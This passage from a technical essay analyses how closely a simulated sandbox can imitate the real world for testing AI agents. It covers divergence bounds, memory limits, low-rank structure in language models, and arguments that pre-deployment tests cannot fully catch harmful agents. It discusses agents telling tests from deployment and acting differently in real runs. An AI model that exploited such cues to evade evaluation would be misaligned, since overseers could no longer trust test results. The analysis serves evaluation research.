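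which is at most one half plus half the total variation distance. For example, if saving a file fails 10% of the time in the world and 20% in the sandbox, the distance for a single save is 0.1. The best method is to answer "sandbox" after a failure, and it is right 55% of the time.

For long runs it is easier to start from the *divergence* of the sandbox from the world, which is the average, over runs of the world, of the natural logarithm of P(run)/Q(run), measured in nats. Each run's probability is a product of one factor per step. The agent's choices have the same probabilities in both places and cancel, so the logarithm is a sum of the errors at each step. If the expected error is at most 10⁻⁵ nats per step, 1,000 steps give at most 0.01 nats. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most the square root of half the divergence, which here is √0.005 ≈ 0.071. Nobody can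 therefore guess correctly whether a run came from the world or the sandbox more than about 53.5% of the time.

An error of 10⁻⁵ nats is about the difference between a fair coin and one that lands heads 50.22% of the time. For these two coins, we can compare the bound with the best guessing rate that is actually possible:

| Steps | Divergence (nats) | Bound on correct guesses | Best possible for the coins |
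|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 53.5% | 52.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 61.2% | 58.8% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 85.4% | 76.0% |

The same distance limits how much an agent's behaviour can differ between the sandbox and the world. With a distance of 0.071, the probability that the agent deletes the backups differs by at most 7.1 percentage points. This bound is useful for common behaviour but of little use for rare disasters. If an agent never deletes the backups in the sandbox, the bound still allows it to do so in 7% of real runs. Getting the difference below one in 10,000 this way would require a total divergence below 2 × 10⁻⁸ nats, or 2 × 10⁻¹¹ per step over 1,000 steps.

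The calculation also assumes that the error stays small for the agent under test. A small average error over another agent's logs does not guarantee this, as the combination lock example showed.

### How much memory approximation saves

Accepting small errors hardly reduces the memory that the file needs. If the agent saves a random kilobyte (8,192 bits) and the sandbox keeps only 8,182 bits, the chance that it returns the correct file is at most 1 in 1,024, since each missing bit halves the chance. If the evaluator accepts a file with 1% of its bits wrong, Claude Shannon's rate-distortion theory gives a minimum of about 7,530 bits, a saving of 8%.

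Sarah Marzen and James Crutchfield applied this theory to prediction in 2016. They asked how few bits about the past a model can keep if its predictions may fall short of the best possible ones by a given amount. If no shortfall is allowed, the model must keep the predictive states. The approach helps most with predicting worlds like the hidden bit, where many predictive states differ very little.

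Finesso and colleagues instead fix the number of hidden states and look for the hidden Markov model with the smallest long-run divergence per step. No general formula for this rate is known, even when the process is itself a hidden Markov model, so they minimise a divergence between Hankel matrices. They also require the model to give a positive probability to every string the process can produce, because ruling out even one can make the divergence infinite. If the model is a Markov chain, whose state is the last symbol shown, they have an exact answer, which is the chain that has the same probabilities as the process for each symbol given the one before.

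For the 60/40 process from the section on identifiability, the best one-state model is a fair coin, and its divergence is about 0.00096 nats per step. At that rate, the bound on correct guesses reaches 53.5% after about ten steps. The best Markov chain outputs 0 with probability 0.52 after a 0 and 0.48 after a 1, which lowers the divergence to about 0.00016 nats per step. This chain has two states, the same number as the hidden Markov model that reproduces the process exactly.

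Jayakumar Subramanian and colleagues judge approximations by their effect on decisions. Their *approximate information state* is a summary of the history that predicts the next reward and the next summary to within given errors. They prove that an agent planning with this summary loses reward in proportion to those errors, and loses more as it gives more weight to the distant future. The result is useful when the agent's reward is known, but a sandbox has to work for agents whose aims the evaluator doesn't know, and a detail that is irrelevant to one reward may matter to another.

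Approximation saves far more memory when the influence of the past fades. *The Cost of Long Memory* (Song, 2026) studies forecasts in which the weight of an observation j steps back is proportional to j^(−α), with α above 1. No finite linear model has exactly these weights, but the number of state variables needed for a forecast error τ grows only like the square of log(1/τ), so reducing the error from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸ takes roughly four times as many variables. For the same reduction, a forecaster that instead rereads the most recent observations would need to reread about 100 times as many if α is 1.5. These results concern the squared error of a linear forecast, not the chance of telling a sandbox from the world. They suggest that a sandbox needs little memory to imitate a slowly fading background, such as the general tone of a conversation, but they don't suggest the same for a saved file,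 whose influence does not fade.

### How low the rank of text is

Language models provide some evidence about how much of the past matters in ordinary text. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, measured tables with one row for each history and one group of columns for each future. The entries are *logits*, here the log probabilities of each possible next token after the history followed by the future, shifted to average zero over the vocabulary.

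The experiments used five trained models with one to seven billion parameters: OLMo-1b, OLMo-7b, Llama-1b, Gemma-1b and Mamba-1.4b. The main tables had about 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures, taken from Wikipedia excerpts of at most 200 characters. For each future, the 50 most likely tokens were kept.

The i-th singular value fell roughly like i^(−a), with a slightly above 1/2 for most of the tables. The exponent a was 0.536 for OLMo-7b and 0.374 for OLMo-1b before any training. The threshold is 1/2 because the error of a low-rank approximation depends on the sum of the squares of the singular values it drops. If a is above 1/2, that sum stays finite however large the table grows, so a fixed rank is enough for any given relative error, whereas below 1/2 the necessary rank grows in proportion to the size of the table. Smaller tables gave nearly the same exponents, which suggests the pattern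 continues for larger ones.

A fixed rank can still be very large. With an exponent of 0.536, the remaining error is proportional to the rank raised to the power −0.036. If this held for a table of unlimited size, halving the error would require multiplying the rank by about 200 million.

The second set of measurements is somewhat more favourable. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, used 4,000 histories and futures of up to 20 tokens generated by OLMo2-1b. For ranks from 5 to 500, the average error of the best approximations they found scaled as the rank to the power −0.1. The error drops by only about 37% over that range, and halving it takes about 1,000 times the rank. The paper also proves that a learner who can ask for the logits after any text can efficiently build a copy of a low-rank model that is close in total variation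 distance. However, the proof requires the error to fall much faster with rank, as a power law with a much larger exponent than the measured one.

The logits still have linear structure. Golowich and colleagues wrote the logits for one prompt as a weighted sum of the logits for other prompts, then generated 15 tokens using only those other prompts. The output was closer to the original model's than the output of the same model given only the last five tokens. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) also finds that a low-rank table of logits fits the next-token frequencies of natural text well, but leaves open whether this holds for larger samples.

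None of these ranks is the rank of the Hankel matrix, which holds probabilities instead of logarithms, and they can be very different from it. For the saved file, a simulator can store +20 for each 1 and −20 for each 0, then use the stored number as the log-odds of a 1 when the agent reads that bit. It returns all 8,192 bits correctly with probability 99.998%. The table of log-odds has rank 8,192, while the table of probabilities for whole files has rank 2^8192 when the copy is exact. Each stored number takes only one bit, so the storage bound still holds.

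Golowich and colleagues prove that a language model has low logit rank if and only if a simple kind of simulator can reproduce it. The simulator's state is a list of numbers whose length equals the rank. Each new token determines a matrix that multiplies the state. A linear readout then gives the logits, and softmax converts them to probabilities. The matrices may change from one step to the next. Using the same matrices at every step can require multiplying the length of the list by the number of tokens in the text.

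For a text sandbox, the measurements suggest that a vector of a few hundred numbers captures some of what a short passage implies about the next one, with errors that shrink very slowly as the vector grows. The measurements do not test whether a simulated colleague remembers a promise made 50 pages earlier, and they do not cover a computer's responses to commands, where a single wrong character can matter.

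### What a test in the sandbox can support

An evaluator needs more than accurate statistics. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) defines a sandbox as a bounded, instrumented experiment on a stand-in for the deployed system. The paper requires any claim about deployment based on the sandbox's results to include assumptions about fidelity, coverage of relevant situations, observability, containment, transfer to the real system, and governance. Under its weakest-link rule, a strong result on one of these can't make up for a weak result on another.

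Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo also argue that how faithful a sandbox must be depends on the claim it is used to support. A text sandbox with real file software and scripted email replies may be good evidence about whether an agent overwrites files, but it is poor evidence about whether the agent would pressure a colleague into sharing a password. Averaging the two error rates would hide this difference. They warn that someone may tamper with the monitoring or the records, in which case even a perfect simulation gives bad evidence.

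In a forum post, Vojta argues that the situations where mistakes would do the most damage are also the hardest to stage in a test. An agent that helps run a company or conducts scientific research works with large amounts of private data and may act on it in many ways. A realistic test needs all this data, and the documents must be consistent with one another. If an invoice and a bank statement should show the same random six-digit reference number, two modules that each draw it independently will agree only once in a million runs on average. Vojta concludes that pre-deployment testing alone cannot be enough for capable systems with harmful aims.

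The argument is a conjecture, and Vojta says that proving it would require a rigorous way to measure a task's complexity. The main work is deciding what the invented documents should say and how the people and systems in them should respond. The storage bound suggests that memory is a smaller problem, since even a terabyte of documents fits on a cheap disk. An organisation that can copy its own records has much less to decide than an outside evaluator who has to invent them, although privacy and security may rule out copying.

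One remedy in the post is to limit what information the agent can get, both in tests and in deployment, which makes the interface smaller. If an agent may read only twenty approved documents and write one kilobyte, a sandbox can easily reproduce its documents and storage exactly. But the most valuable tasks often need the most information, so the limit may remove the reason for using the agent. Applying the limit only during tests avoids this problem, but then the sandbox reproduces an interface that the deployed agent doesn't have.

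The post also proposes asking the agent to limit how much it explores its surroundings, testing it on situations that could have been real, examining its internal workings, and monitoring it after deployment. Vojta expects these measures to be worth trying but not to solve the problem. Monitoring doesn't require simulating the world, but it can reveal a harmful action only when the agent is already able to carry it out.
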